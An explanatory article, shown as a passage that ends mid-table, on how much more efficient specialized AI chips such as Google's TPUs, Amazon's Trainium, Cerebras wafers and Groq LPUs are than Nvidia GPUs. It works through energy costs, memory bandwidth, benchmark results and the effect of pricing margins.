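# How much more efficient specialized AI chips are than GPUs

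## What is being compared, and why could a specialized chip beat a GPU?

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a programmable processor that carries out thousands of calculations in parallel. Engineers first designed GPUs to draw video-game images, but AI companies now buy them more than any other chip. Google designs its own chip for neural networks, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), as does Amazon with Trainium, and smaller companies such as Cerebras and Groq have built others. Their makers say these chips do more work per watt or per dollar than a GPU. Published estimates of the advantage range from less than one, meaning the GPU is more efficient, to about a hundred.

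Chips range from general to specialized. A central processing unit (CPU), the main chip of a laptop or server, runs any program. A GPU is also programmable but is worth using only for work that splits into many similar pieces. An AI ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), such as a TPU or Trainium, is more specialized because its designers keep the operations that neural networks need and drop most of the rest. TPUs and Trainium are still programmable, so a new model usually needs new software, not a new chip. Fixed-function chips, such as Bitcoin miners, are the most specialized, and each can run only one algorithm or one model.

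GPUs have moved in both directions along this scale. Dally, Keckler and Kirk trace the history in *Evolution of the Graphics Processing Unit (GPU)*; Bill Dally is chief scientist of Nvidia, the leading GPU maker. Nvidia's GeForce 256, released in 1999, drew images with a hardwired pipeline. Programmable stages followed from 2001, and in 2006 Nvidia opened its chips to general scientific programming. In 2017 it added circuits that only multiply small matrices. A modern GPU is therefore already partly an AI ASIC, which explains much of the disagreement about the size of the gap.

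Comparisons of specialized chips and GPUs often use two measures. Performance per watt is the work a chip does per second divided by the power it draws. Since a watt is a joule per second, this equals work per joule. Performance per dollar is work divided by cost, which can mean production cost, purchase price, rental price or total cost of ownership (TCO). TCO covers buying, housing, powering and running a chip over its life.

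### Why neural networks suit special hardware

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to each sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix of weights, so one pass through it takes a million multiplications and about as many additions, but only a thousand uses of the simple function.

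Google described its first TPU in *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017). The paper distinguishes training, the development phase that determines a network's weights, from inference, the production phase in which the finished network answers requests. Inference sends data forward through the network's weight matrices. Training does the same and then sends the errors backward through them to correct the weights, so both phases are mostly matrix multiplication.

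In *The Deep Learning Revolution and Its Implications for Computer Architecture* (2019), Google's Jeff Dean listed three properties of neural networks that help chip designers: they tolerate low-precision numbers, they combine a handful of operations in different ways, and they don't need the machinery that speeds up ordinary programs on a CPU, such as circuits that guess which instruction will come next. He concluded that a chip could specialize in low-precision matrix arithmetic "and not much else" and still be programmable.

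### Where the energy goes

Before a GPU without matrix circuits can compute one multiply-add (a × b + c), it must fetch an instruction, decode it to select the operation, and fetch the operands, the numbers to work on. In a lecture at the National University of Singapore, part of the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026), Dally put the energy for fetching and decoding at about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) and the energy for the arithmetic at 1.5, which is less than a twentieth of the total.

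Operands cost more the farther away they are. Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, gave these figures, most of them from the Stanford engineer Mark Horowitz and for an old 45-nanometre manufacturing process:

| Step | Energy in picojoules |
|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 |
| 16-bit floating-point addition | 0.4 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 |
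| Reading 32 bits from a small memory beside the arithmetic unit | 5 |
| Reading 32 bits from a large memory elsewhere on the chip | 50 |
| Reading 32 bits from a separate memory chip | 640 |

The on-chip memory in the table is SRAM, which is fast but takes up a lot of expensive silicon. AI chips keep most of their data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor. The energy figures are lower for chips made with current processes, but the energy needed for arithmetic has fallen while the energy needed to send a bit along a wire has hardly fallen, so the distance data travels matters more now than it does in the table's figures.

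A designer can therefore try to beat a general chip at matrix multiplication by building one that issues fewer instructions and reuses each number many times after loading it.

### The systolic array

The TPU does both with a systolic array, a grid of small multiply-add cells through which numbers move in step. Each cell holds one weight. Inputs move from left to right, and partial sums move down.

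For example, suppose a two-by-two grid has the weights 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 and 4 in the bottom row. The first input is the pair (5, 6) and the second is (7, 8). The first number of each pair enters the top row, and the second enters the bottom row one step later.

| Step | Top left (weight 1) | Top right (weight 2) | Bottom left (weight 3) | Bottom right (weight 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
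| 1 | 5 × 1 = 5 | | | |
| 2 | 7 × 1 = 7 | 5 × 2 = 10 | 6 × 3 + 5 = **23** | |
| 3 | | 7 × 2 = 14 | 8 × 3 + 7 = **31** | 6 × 4 + 10 = **34** |
| 4 | | | | 8 × 4 + 14 = **46** |

The results, (23, 34) for the first pair and (31, 46) for the second, leave at the bottom. The grid has done eight multiplications with eight reads, four for the weights and four for the inputs. A processor that fetched both factors for every multiplication would have needed sixteen reads. Larger grids avoid more reads because each input is used in more multiplications. The first TPU has 256 rows and 256 columns, or 65,536 cells, and uses each input it reads in 256 multiplications.

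Control logic takes up only 2% of that chip's die (the piece of silicon), according to Jouppi and colleagues. Data buffers fill 37%, arithmetic 30% and connections to the outside 10%. The chip has about a dozen kinds of instruction, and a single one can keep the array busy for thousands of clock cycles. By contrast, John Hennessy of Stanford, in slides from January 2026, put control at 30% of an Intel CPU core and arithmetic at 21%.

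### Tensor cores and the limit on the gain

Nvidia responded with the tensor core, a matrix circuit it introduced with the V100 GPU in 2017. One instruction, called HMMA, multiplies two four-by-four matrices of 16-bit numbers and adds the result to a third matrix. The GPU therefore does 64 multiplications and 64 additions after fetching and decoding a single instruction. A later instruction, IMMA, does 1,024 operations on 8-bit integers.

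How much could a dedicated chip still save? Suppose that an operation takes energy E and that a share f of it is overhead. A chip that removed all the overhead and changed nothing else would need (1 − f)E, so each joule would do at most 1/(1 − f) times as much work. Dally's energy figures for four GPU instructions give these limits:

| Instruction | Operations | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Overhead share f | Largest gain 1/(1 − f) |
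|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFMA: one multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 | 30 | 95% | 21 |
| HDP4A: four multiply-adds | 8 | 6 | 30 | 83% | 6 |
| HMMA: tensor core, 16-bit | 128 | 110 | 30 | 21% | 1.27 |
| IMMA: tensor core, 8-bit integer | 1,024 | 160 | 30 | 16% | 1.19 |

(Dally's own slides list the overhead as 2000%, 500%, 22% and 16%. The first two numbers are ratios of overhead to arithmetic, while the last two fit overhead as a share of the total, so the table recalculates all four as shares.)

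Specialization could therefore gain a factor of 21 over the old instruction, but only about a quarter over the tensor core. In the Singapore lecture, Dally put the overhead of Nvidia's current GPUs at about 11%, which leaves a possible gain of roughly 1.12 times. Dally, Turakhia and Han (2020) made a similar estimate in *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators*. They calculated that arithmetic takes 77% of the energy of an HMMA instruction and 87% of an IMMA, and wrote that a TPU could be at most 23% or 13% "more efficient". Those percentages are energy savings, equivalent to 1.30 and 1.15 times as much work per joule.

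Dally works for a company that sells GPUs, which benefits from this result. The numbers are also estimates based on a 45-nanometre energy table, not measurements on a commercial GPU. But the mechanism isn't in dispute. In the talk *ML*, Jouppi (2024), the TPU's lead architect, likewise attributed most of the energy that conventional processors spend on matrix multiplication to control logic, SRAM and register accesses. How much the bound leaves out is debatable. Dally and colleagues concede that it covers only the core multiplication, and that a dedicated chip may be better at moving data to and from its on-chip memories. GPU buyers also pay for circuits that sit idle during matrix work, so an ASIC's advantage per dollar can be larger than its advantage per watt.

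Their article compares ASICs with GPUs on tasks for which the GPU has a dedicated instruction and tasks for which it doesn't. In matching gene sequences, for which the GPU had no special circuit, an ASIC did about 64 times as much work per joule. In image recognition, where the GPU had tensor cores, the ASIC did about 2.1 times as much. The article attributes that smaller gap mainly to the type of memory attached to each chip, as the two were nearly equal in arithmetic per watt.

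### When the chip waits for memory

Arithmetic units can work only as fast as numbers reach them. Dividing a chip's peak speed by its memory bandwidth gives the number of operations it must perform on each byte it reads to stay busy. Dally lists the Nvidia H100 at about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations and 3.4 trillion bytes per second, or about 290 operations per byte. Hennessy's figures for the seventh-generation TPU, 2,300 trillion operations and 7.37 trillion bytes per second, give about 310, so the GPU and the ASIC are nearly equal by this measure.

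Language models fall on both sides of the threshold. They read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. While reading a prompt (prefill), a model processes all the tokens at once and uses each weight for many of them, so arithmetic limits its speed. While writing (decode), it produces one token at a time and has to read every weight again for each one. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so a chip serving a single user performs about one operation per byte read during decode.

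For example, the weights of a 20-billion-weight model occupy 40 billion bytes. An H100 needs about 12 milliseconds to read them, but only 0.04 milliseconds at peak speed to do the arithmetic for one token. If a rival chip had the same memory but did the arithmetic instantly, the user would notice no difference. Reading the weights also takes far more energy than the arithmetic. At the rates in the energy table, fetching one weight from a separate memory chip takes about 320 picojoules, and using it takes 1.5 picojoules.

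Operators get around this by batching, which means serving many users together so that each weight they read is used for several users. Batching lowers interactivity, the number of tokens per second that each user receives. It also helps only in part, because the chip still has to read a separate record of each user's conversation.

Faster memory helps much more than faster arithmetic here. In *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*, Dally (2023) projected that a hypothetical H100-generation GPU with ten times the memory bandwidth would run a 20-billion-weight model 3.6 times faster with large batches, and 8.9 times faster when each token had to arrive within 20 milliseconds. Google had met the same limit years earlier with its first TPU, which needed about 1,350 multiply-adds per byte of weights to run at full speed. Four of the six networks Google tested supplied between 64 and 200. In Google's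 simulations, quadrupling the memory bandwidth tripled average performance, while quadrupling the clock rate did almost nothing for those four networks.

A specialized chip can address the memory problem by keeping the weights in SRAM, as Groq and Cerebras do. This can greatly increase speed per user, but the gains come from using a much more expensive kind of memory and have little to do with removing instruction overhead.

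### What moves a published ratio

Any claim that chip A is a certain number of times better than chip B depends on four choices, each of which can change the result by more than the tensor-core bound.

The choice of baseline GPU, including its age, matters most in these comparisons. On Dally's chart of peak inference speed, the H100 is 3.2 times as fast as the A100, the generation before it, so comparing an ASIC with the A100 instead of the H100 makes its speed advantage look about three times as large. Google compared its first TPU with the Nvidia K80, a GPU without tensor cores. Many forecasters count AI hardware in H100-equivalents, amounts of computing performance equal to one H100, which at least keeps the baseline the same.

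Comparisons can also use either peak performance, which is the figure on the specification sheet, or delivered performance, which is what a chip completes on a real task. The first TPU had a peak of 92 trillion operations per second but delivered an average of 21.4 trillion across Google's six networks, ranging from 2.8 trillion to 86 trillion. Software also affects delivered performance. Dally said in Singapore that six months of tuning made the H100 between 2.5 and 3 times faster in a standard benchmark, with no change to the hardware.

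The number format is the easiest of the four to overlook. FP16, FP8 and FP4 store each number in 16, 8 and 4 bits. Fewer bits mean less data to move and much smaller multipliers. By Dean's count, the core of a 32-bit floating-point multiplier needs 576 one-bit adders, while the core of a multiplier for bfloat16, the 16-bit format Google designed for its TPUs, needs 64. An H100's peak speed doubles when it switches from FP16 to FP8, and doubles again if the software can skip zeros in a fixed pattern. Comparing one chip's FP8 figure with another's FP16 figure therefore mostly measures the difference in format, and a model may lose quality in the smaller format.

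The comparison also depends on whose costs are counted. Google pays to develop and produce a TPU, whereas a company that buys a GPU also pays Nvidia's profit margin, so the two can face very different cost ratios for the same pair of chips. Jouppi and colleagues could not publish what Google pays, so they used watts as a stand-in for total cost. The TPU server's performance per watt was 14 to 16 times the GPU server's when they included the host CPUs' power, and 25 to 29 times when they left it out.

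Depending on choices like these, the same chip can look 1,000 times more efficient or barely more efficient. In Dally's 45-nanometre figures, a multiply-add in a GPU's tensor core uses about 2.2 picojoules including overhead, and a dedicated chip that did the same arithmetic without overhead would use about 1.7. Dally estimates that a CPU's instruction overhead is roughly a hundred times a GPU's, so a CPU that performs one multiply-add per instruction uses about 3,000 picojoules. The dedicated chip therefore does about 1,700 times as much work per joule as the CPU, but only 1.27 times as much as the GPU. Its advantage over the CPU would be much smaller if the CPU applied each instruction to many numbers at once.

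## How large an advantage have Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium shown?

In 2017 Jouppi and colleagues reported that one die of Google's first TPU ran the company's neural networks 13 to 15 times as fast as one die of Nvidia's K80. The lower figure averages six networks equally, and the higher one weights them by how much Google used each. On individual networks, the TPU ranged from no faster than the K80 to 60 times as fast. The TPU server's performance per watt was 14 to 29 times that of the K80 server, as mentioned earlier. Later TPUs have shown much smaller leads over the GPUs of their day.

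### The first TPU and the K80

A time limit accounts for part of the 2017 gap. For one network, MLP0, Google's developers wanted the chip to answer 99% of requests within 7 milliseconds. Large batches take longer to finish, so the K80 met the limit only with batches of 16 requests, which reduced its speed to 13,461 answers per second, or 37% of its maximum. The TPU met the limit with batches of 200 and produced 225,000 answers per second, or 80% of its maximum. The TPU was therefore 16.7 times as fast as the K80 under the limit, but would have been 7.7 times as fast with both chips at top speed, which was 280,000 answers per second for the TPU and 36,465 for the K80.

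The chips also used different number formats. The TPU multiplied 8-bit integers, which the K80 did not support. Google also used a CPU as a baseline, and converting one network to 8-bit arithmetic made it run about 3.5 times faster on that CPU.

Nvidia objected to the choice of GPU. In The Next Platform's *Does Google's TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?*, Nvidia vice president Ian Buck said that his company had designed the K80's architecture in 2009, before anyone had tried deep learning research on GPUs. By 2017 that architecture was two generations old. Nvidia instead offered its P40, a 2016 GPU that handles 8-bit integers, and claimed that it gave twice as many answers per second as the TPU when each answer had to arrive within 10 milliseconds. Google's networks were private, so Nvidia had to use GoogLeNet, a public image-recognition network, which meant the comparison was not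 like for like.

The P40 also draws more power than the TPU. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Pits Tesla P40 Inference GPU Against Google's TPU* lists them at 250 and 75 watts. If Nvidia's factor of two is right, the TPU still did about 1.7 times as much work per watt (250/75 ÷ 2), far below 14. That figure understates the advantage of the TPU's design, because the P40's newer manufacturing process by itself roughly doubled performance per watt. Jouppi and colleagues responded that Nvidia had not released the P40 when Google deployed the TPU in 2015, and that giving the TPU the K80's faster memory would have tripled its speed for about 10 extra watts.

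### TPU v4 and the A100

A later Google comparison with Nvidia avoided the problem of an old baseline. In *TPU v4*, Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023) compared Google's TPU v4 with Nvidia's A100, which both entered service in 2020 and were made with a 7-nanometre process. They used results from MLPerf, an industry benchmark in which companies report how long their systems take to train certain networks. They also measured the power that each chip and its memory drew.

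| Network | TPU v4 speed relative to A100 | A100 power | TPU v4 power | TPU v4 work per joule relative to A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (language) | 1.15 | 380 W | 197 W | 2.2 |
| ResNet (images) | 1.67 | 273 W | 206 W | 2.2 |

The last column multiplies the speed ratio by the power ratio. It is approximate because the speeds come from systems of about 4,100 chips and the power figures from systems of 64. The A100 has the higher peak speed, by a factor of 1.13, so anyone comparing specification sheets would have wrongly expected it to win.

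Removing the tensor core's instruction overhead could gain a chip only a factor of 1.27, so something else must contribute to the factor of 2.2. The TPU v4 has four times as much on-chip SRAM as the A100, and Google's engineers found that its performance per watt was 1.24 times higher with all of that memory on than with most of it off. They suspect that the rest of the TPU's advantage comes from the GPU's register file, which is 100 times larger, its smaller matrix units, which reuse each input 4 times compared with 128 times in the TPU, and the longer wires on its larger die. They say they cannot be sure without more work.

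These are Google's measurements of its own chip, and by 2023 Nvidia had a faster GPU, the H100. Google left it out because the big cloud companies did not yet offer it when Google did the research. Still, this comparison is a better guide to the difference in hardware than the 2017 paper, since the two chips it compares were the same age and made with the same manufacturing process.

### Ironwood and Blackwell

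In September 2026 the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published the first outside results on its inference benchmark, InferenceX, for Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared Ironwood with the B200 and B300, two Nvidia GPUs from Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. Every chip ran Qwen3.5 397B, an openly available model with 397 billion weights, in FP8. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of prompt and 1,000 of answer. Serving was "aggregated", meaning that the same chips processed the prompts and generated the answers.

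| Measure | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second per chip, at 20 tokens per second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token at that setting | 5.41 s | 3.75 s | 2.40 s |
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens per second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens, at a median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

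At 20 tokens per second per user, Ironwood produced 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200. Tokens per dollar are throughput divided by hourly cost, so this lead splits into two factors:

1.50 (tokens per dollar) = 1.05 (throughput) × 1.43 (hourly cost)

Nearly all of the lead at this setting comes from Ironwood's lower hourly cost. The lead of 1.43 applies to a company that buys Ironwood chips from Google. Google itself pays less, $1.03 per chip-hour, which raises the lead to 1.77. These ratios imply that an outside owner pays about $1.21 an hour for an Ironwood chip and $1.73 for a B200. All of these costs are SemiAnalysis's estimates.

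Ironwood's lead shrinks when users want faster answers. At 100 tokens per second, it delivers 1.23 times as much throughput per dollar as the B200. Since the chips' hourly costs don't change with speed, Ironwood's throughput must be about 14% lower than the B200's. At a median response time of around 30 seconds, the B200 was cheaper to use.

Google's engineers helped produce these results. The tuning took hundreds of hours, Google picked Qwen3.5 as the first model to tune, and the software was still in private testing. The choice of model matters because Ironwood's systolic arrays are 256 cells wide, and the software has to pad narrower matrices with zeros. One part of Llama 3 8B uses matrices 128 wide, so at most half of the array does useful work there. In OpenAI's gpt-oss they are 64 wide, so at most a quarter does. GPUs multiply in smaller tiles and lose much less. The 1.50 figure may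 therefore not carry over to models whose matrices fit the arrays poorly, although Ibarra and colleagues expect Ironwood's results to improve as its software matures.

Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs beat Google's Ironwood TPUs if the test allows FP4, a number format that Blackwell has circuits for and Ironwood doesn't. The GPUs therefore keep the lead for anyone who accepts some loss of quality. Nvidia can also win with disaggregated serving, in which one pool of chips processes prompts (prefill) and another generates answers (decode). Prefill is limited by arithmetic speed and decode by memory bandwidth, so an operator gains by sizing and tuning each pool separately. Google has served its Gemini models this way for years, but in September its software for outside customers could not yet do it well. When Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked GPUs, used disaggregated serving and Ironwood did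 not, the GPUs did about 30% more work per dollar at medium response times, and the two were close at short and long ones.

Nvidia has since responded with a submission of its own, according to Shan, Ibarra and Quilici (2026) in *The Iron(wood) Throne*. Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?*, estimated that Nvidia's next rack, Vera Rubin NVL72, produces about 1.5 times as many tokens per dollar as the GB200 rack at up to 100 tokens per second per user, and 3 times as many at 200. Per megawatt, it produces about 2 times as many tokens as the GB300 rack at the lower speeds and 4 times as many at the higher one. The data came from the cloud company CoreWeave, which ran an older model on a pre-production rack, and SemiAnalysis had not verified them. If the data are accurate, the gain from one new GPU generation is at least as large as Ironwood's whole lead over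 the B200.

Google Cloud advertises 80% more inference per dollar for its new TPU 8i than for the previous TPU, and Converge Digest reports Google's claim of up to twice the performance per watt. Both figures compare one TPU with another, so they don't show how TPUs compare with Nvidia's chips, but the gains are similar in size to Nvidia's own at ordinary speeds.

### How much of the gap is Nvidia's margin?

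The research group Epoch AI has estimated how much computing power a dollar buys on each chip. It multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so that a chip doesn't score higher just for using a smaller number format, and divides by the price. The TPU v6e scores 5.9 times as high as an H100 at its 2025 price, Trainium2 4.4 times, Nvidia's GB300 2.3 times and its GB200 1.8 times.

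However, Epoch measures the chips' prices in two different ways. Nvidia sells its chips, so Epoch uses the sale price, which includes Nvidia's profit. Google and Amazon mostly keep their chips, so Epoch uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. Epoch warns that this makes TPUs and Trainium look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer.

How much could this matter? Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, put Nvidia's markup at about four times its production cost, a gross margin of roughly 75%. As an illustration only, suppose that this markup applied equally to every Nvidia chip on Epoch's list, and that Nvidia sold them all at cost:

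| Chip | Performance per dollar at Epoch's prices (H100 = 1) | With Nvidia's markup removed |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| GB200 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| GB300 | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| Trainium2 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| TPU v6e | 5.9 | 5.9 |

Without Nvidia's profit in its price, the GB300 would go from less than half of the TPU v6e's score to 1.6 times that score. This comparison unfairly favors Nvidia, because the TPU's price still includes a partner's profit. If the partner's gross margin were about 37%, the two chips would score the same at production cost. Even so, margins alone are large enough to explain the entire gap in Epoch's figures, so the figures don't show that the TPU is a better chip.

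Comparisons of peak figures may also understate the TPU's performance relative to GPUs. Nvidia's chips lower their clock speed under heavy load to stay within their power limits. Patel and colleagues report that GPUs of the H100's generation reached about 80% of their advertised peak, and Blackwell GPUs less, in tests designed to push them as hard as possible. They think Google's specifications are closer to what its chips can sustain, because Google had little reason to advertise a chip it didn't sell.

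By their estimates, Ironwood's advantage over a GB200 is larger for Google than for its customers. Google's total cost of ownership is about 44% lower with Ironwood, and the chip's peak speed and memory bandwidth are about 10% lower, so Google gets about 1.6 times as much peak performance per dollar (0.90/0.56). A customer who rents from Google also pays Google's margin, so the customer saves at most 30%, which gives a ratio of about 1.3 (0.90/0.70).

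Patel and colleagues also projected a larger advantage in training, but it depends on an assumption about software. They calculated that Anthropic, the maker of Claude and a large TPU customer, could pay 52% less per useful operation on rented Ironwood chips than on GB300s, or get 2.1 times as much work per dollar. This assumes that Anthropic's engineers get 40% of peak speed from the TPU, while GPUs get the usual 30%. The TPU would break even with the GB300 at 19% of its peak speed, so if both chips ran at 30%, the TPU would do about 1.6 times as much work per dollar (30/19).

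A company that saves 30% on chips benefits equally whether the supplier designed better hardware or accepted a smaller profit margin. But a supplier's margin can shrink without any change in hardware. Patel and colleagues estimate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips before it had turned on any TPUs, because Nvidia wanted to keep it as a customer.

### At rental prices

People who rent chips by the hour can get very different results from Epoch's. AIgazine, a news site, describes a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis in which the H100 and the TPU v6e each ran the model Llama 3.3 70B at 30 tokens per second per query. A million tokens cost $1.06 on the H100 and $5.13 on the TPU. By that measure the TPU did about a fifth as much work per dollar, whereas Epoch's figures put it ahead by a factor of 5.9. AIgazine's account is second-hand and deserves little weight on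 its own, but Google's rental margin and weak software for outside users could plausibly reverse the TPU's advantage.

Kishnani, Goel and colleagues (2026) found in *Fine-Tuning and Serving Gemma 4 31B on Google Cloud TPU* that the H100 was 3% cheaper per token than the TPU v6e for short prompts, but the TPU was 41% cheaper for prompts of 4,096 tokens. They also adapted the model to a new task on an older TPU, the v5p, for $56, compared with $119 on H100s. Training plus one hour of serving cost 1.82 times as much on the GPUs, but training plus 24 hours of serving cost only 1.14 times as much, because an hour of serving costs nearly the same on both kinds of chip.

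These ratios depend on Google's list price for its GPUs, which was $11.06 per H100 per hour. At that rate, 98 days of rent would equal the $26,000 that Epoch gives as the 2025 purchase price of an H100. The TPU's advantage could easily disappear for someone who rented H100s more cheaply elsewhere.

### Trainium

Amazon's chip has a shorter public record. Its best result so far comes from AgentX, a SemiAnalysis benchmark that replays the work of AI coding agents. *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark's first dataset came from 393 real sessions with Anthropic's Claude Code. The median request had about 142,000 tokens of input and only 444 of output, so the test depends far more on processing input than the Ironwood test did.

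Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results on November 25, 2026. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) reports that Trainium3 beat the GB300 NVL72 by 4% and did up to 2.28 times as much work per dollar, while the Nvidia system returned its first token sooner. Both ran a 744-billion-weight version of GLM in FP4, so this time Nvidia could use its smallest format. If the 4% and the 2.28 describe the same setting, Trainium3's lower hourly price accounts for a factor of 2.19 and its speed for only 1.04, a split similar to Ironwood's. The results are a preview, Amazon chose what to submit, and the comparison leaves out Vera Rubin.

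Independent evidence on training is more about ease of use than speed. In *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, Chen and Patel (2026) report that SemiAnalysis's engineers worked on Trainium3 for a couple of weeks. The engineers liked it but ran into a few bugs, and they judged its software "nowhere close to the maturity" of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Software maturity matters more for training than for inference because researchers keep changing the model and need software that can handle whatever they try next.

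A fairer price comparison may be possible when Amazon starts selling Trainium directly, which it plans to do from late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). The sale price will include Amazon's profit, just as the price of an Nvidia GPU includes Nvidia's. Amazon is still buying GPUs as well. Matt Garman, the head of its cloud business, said it would deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over the next two years to meet customer demand (Haranas, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, 2026).

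## Could more specialized chips reach the gains seen in Bitcoin mining?

A Bitcoin mining chip does roughly 400 to 800 times as much work per joule as a GPU made with the same manufacturing process. Google's first TPU did at least 14 times as much work per watt as Nvidia's K80, but in tests against GPUs with tensor cores, TPUs and Trainium have led chips of the same age by at most a little over a factor of two. Chips that differ more from GPUs, such as those from Cerebras and Groq and those built for a single model, can generate tokens for one user much faster than GPUs, but their advantage in total tokens per dollar is much smaller or absent.

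### Keeping the weights in SRAM

TPUs keep a model's weights in HBM, as GPUs do, while Cerebras and Groq keep them in SRAM to generate each token faster. Cerebras makes each processor from a whole silicon wafer, which other companies would cut into many chips. Groq links hundreds of ordinary-sized chips, which it calls language processing units (LPUs).

*Compute Forecast* (Romeo Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, lists the bandwidth, memory and cost of ownership of the Cerebras WSE-3 and the H100. The other rows are calculated from those figures, using $2.5 million for the WSE-3 where a single price is needed.

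| | Nvidia H100 | Cerebras WSE-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 3.6 TB/s | 21,000 TB/s |
| Memory | 90 GB | 44 GB |
| Cost of ownership | $40,000 | $2–3 million |
| Bandwidth per $1,000 | 0.09 TB/s | 8.4 TB/s |
| Memory per $1,000 | 2.25 GB | 0.018 GB |
| Number needed to hold a 400 GB model | 5 | 10 |
| Cost of that number | $200,000 | $20–30 million |

The wafer has about 93 times as much bandwidth per dollar, and the H100 has about 128 times as much memory per dollar.

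For a single user of the 400 GB model, five H100s need 22 milliseconds to read all the weights, so they can write at most 45 tokens per second. Ten wafers working one after another would need 19 microseconds, so something other than memory would limit their speed. But the wafers cost about 125 times as much, so they would need to write about 5,600 tokens per second to match the GPUs' tokens per dollar. If the GPUs served 32 users with each reading of the weights and slowed down only slightly, the wafers would need to write a total of about 180,000 tokens per second to match them.

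Every additional user's conversation also takes up memory. Another 90 GB or so costs $40,000 with an H100 and $4–6 million with wafers.

### Groq's chips and what Nvidia did with them

Nvidia now sells Groq's technology. It paid Groq $20 billion to license its designs and hired most of its team, according to Patel, Xie and Nishball's *Nvidia* (2026). CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU* (2026) reports that the license is non-exclusive and dates from December 2025. Groq's second-generation chip never reached the market because the links between chips were too slow, so Nvidia went straight to the third generation, the LP30.

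Nvidia lists Groq's LP30 chip at 500 megabytes of SRAM and 150 TB/s of memory bandwidth. A 400 GB model would need 800 of these chips, or slightly more than three racks of 256. Patel and colleagues estimate that each chip can do 1.2 quadrillion 8-bit operations per second, or 8 operations for each byte it can read. Each user needs two operations per one-byte weight, so a batch of four users is enough to keep the arithmetic units busy. An H100 can in principle serve about 290 users each time it reads the weights before arithmetic limits it. Batching therefore helps the LP30 much less than it helps a GPU.

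Patel and colleagues concluded that LPUs on their own are not economical for serving tokens at scale, although customers may pay a large premium for their speed. Nvidia therefore combines them with GPUs. In each layer of a model, the GPUs handle attention, which reads the stored record of the conversation and needs a lot of memory. The LPUs handle the feed-forward step, which needs only the weights and the current tokens. Amazon is pairing Trainium3 with the Cerebras WSE-3 in a similar way, according to a summary on daily.dev, *Nvidia slaps Groq into new LPX racks for faster AI response*.

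The best public speed result for this hardware came in August 2026, when Nvidia announced that its rack of LP30s, the Groq 3 LPX, had generated 3,400 tokens per second running Gemma 4 31B with a 100,000-token context. Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark, and the nearest rival platform was about a quarter as fast. But StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* points out that Nvidia's result came from a private pre-release service, while its rivals' came from live public ones. A private test service may have fewer users to slow it down.

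Even this speed uses little of the available bandwidth. If each of Gemma's 31 billion weights takes up one byte, reading them all 3,400 times per second requires about 105 TB/s, while one LPX rack has 40,000 TB/s. Delays in moving data between chips probably matter more than bandwidth here, so a chip's advantage in bandwidth can be far larger than its advantage in speed.

Evidence on energy and cost is weaker. Nvidia projects up to 35 times as much throughput per megawatt for trillion-weight models from combining LPX racks with its Vera Rubin GPUs. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration*, the baseline is Blackwell, the previous GPU generation, so the figure includes the gain from newer GPUs, which may account for most of it. StorageReview reports that Nvidia claims a gain of up to 30 times for Vera Rubin over the GB300 rack in a coding test.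 The two claims involve different workloads, so dividing one by the other would not isolate the effect of the LPUs.

Nvidia also projects ten times as much revenue per watt, but this depends on customers paying more for fast tokens, in price tiers that go up to $150 per million. A seller can earn more from such tokens even if the hardware produces fewer of them per dollar. Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* lists deployment economics and utilization among the things not yet tested in production.

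The LP30 has one cost advantage unrelated to its efficiency. It needs no HBM, which is scarce, and Samsung makes it, so producing it doesn't use up Nvidia's manufacturing capacity at TSMC, the company that makes most advanced AI chips.

### Chips built for one architecture or one model

Etched designs chips that run only transformers, the architecture behind most large language models. Taalas specializes further by building the weights of one model into the chip's circuits, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them from memory.

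The 45-nanometre figures used earlier give a rough idea of how much energy built-in weights could save. A GPU needs about 320 picojoules to fetch a 16-bit weight from a separate memory chip and 2.2 picojoules for each multiply-add in a tensor core, including overhead. If it serves B users with each fetch, each multiply-add uses 320/B + 2.2 picojoules. A chip with built-in weights and no instruction overhead would need about 1.7 picojoules.

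| Users served per fetch | GPU energy per multiply-add (pJ) | Gain from built-in weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 322 | 190 |
| 10 | 34 | 20 |
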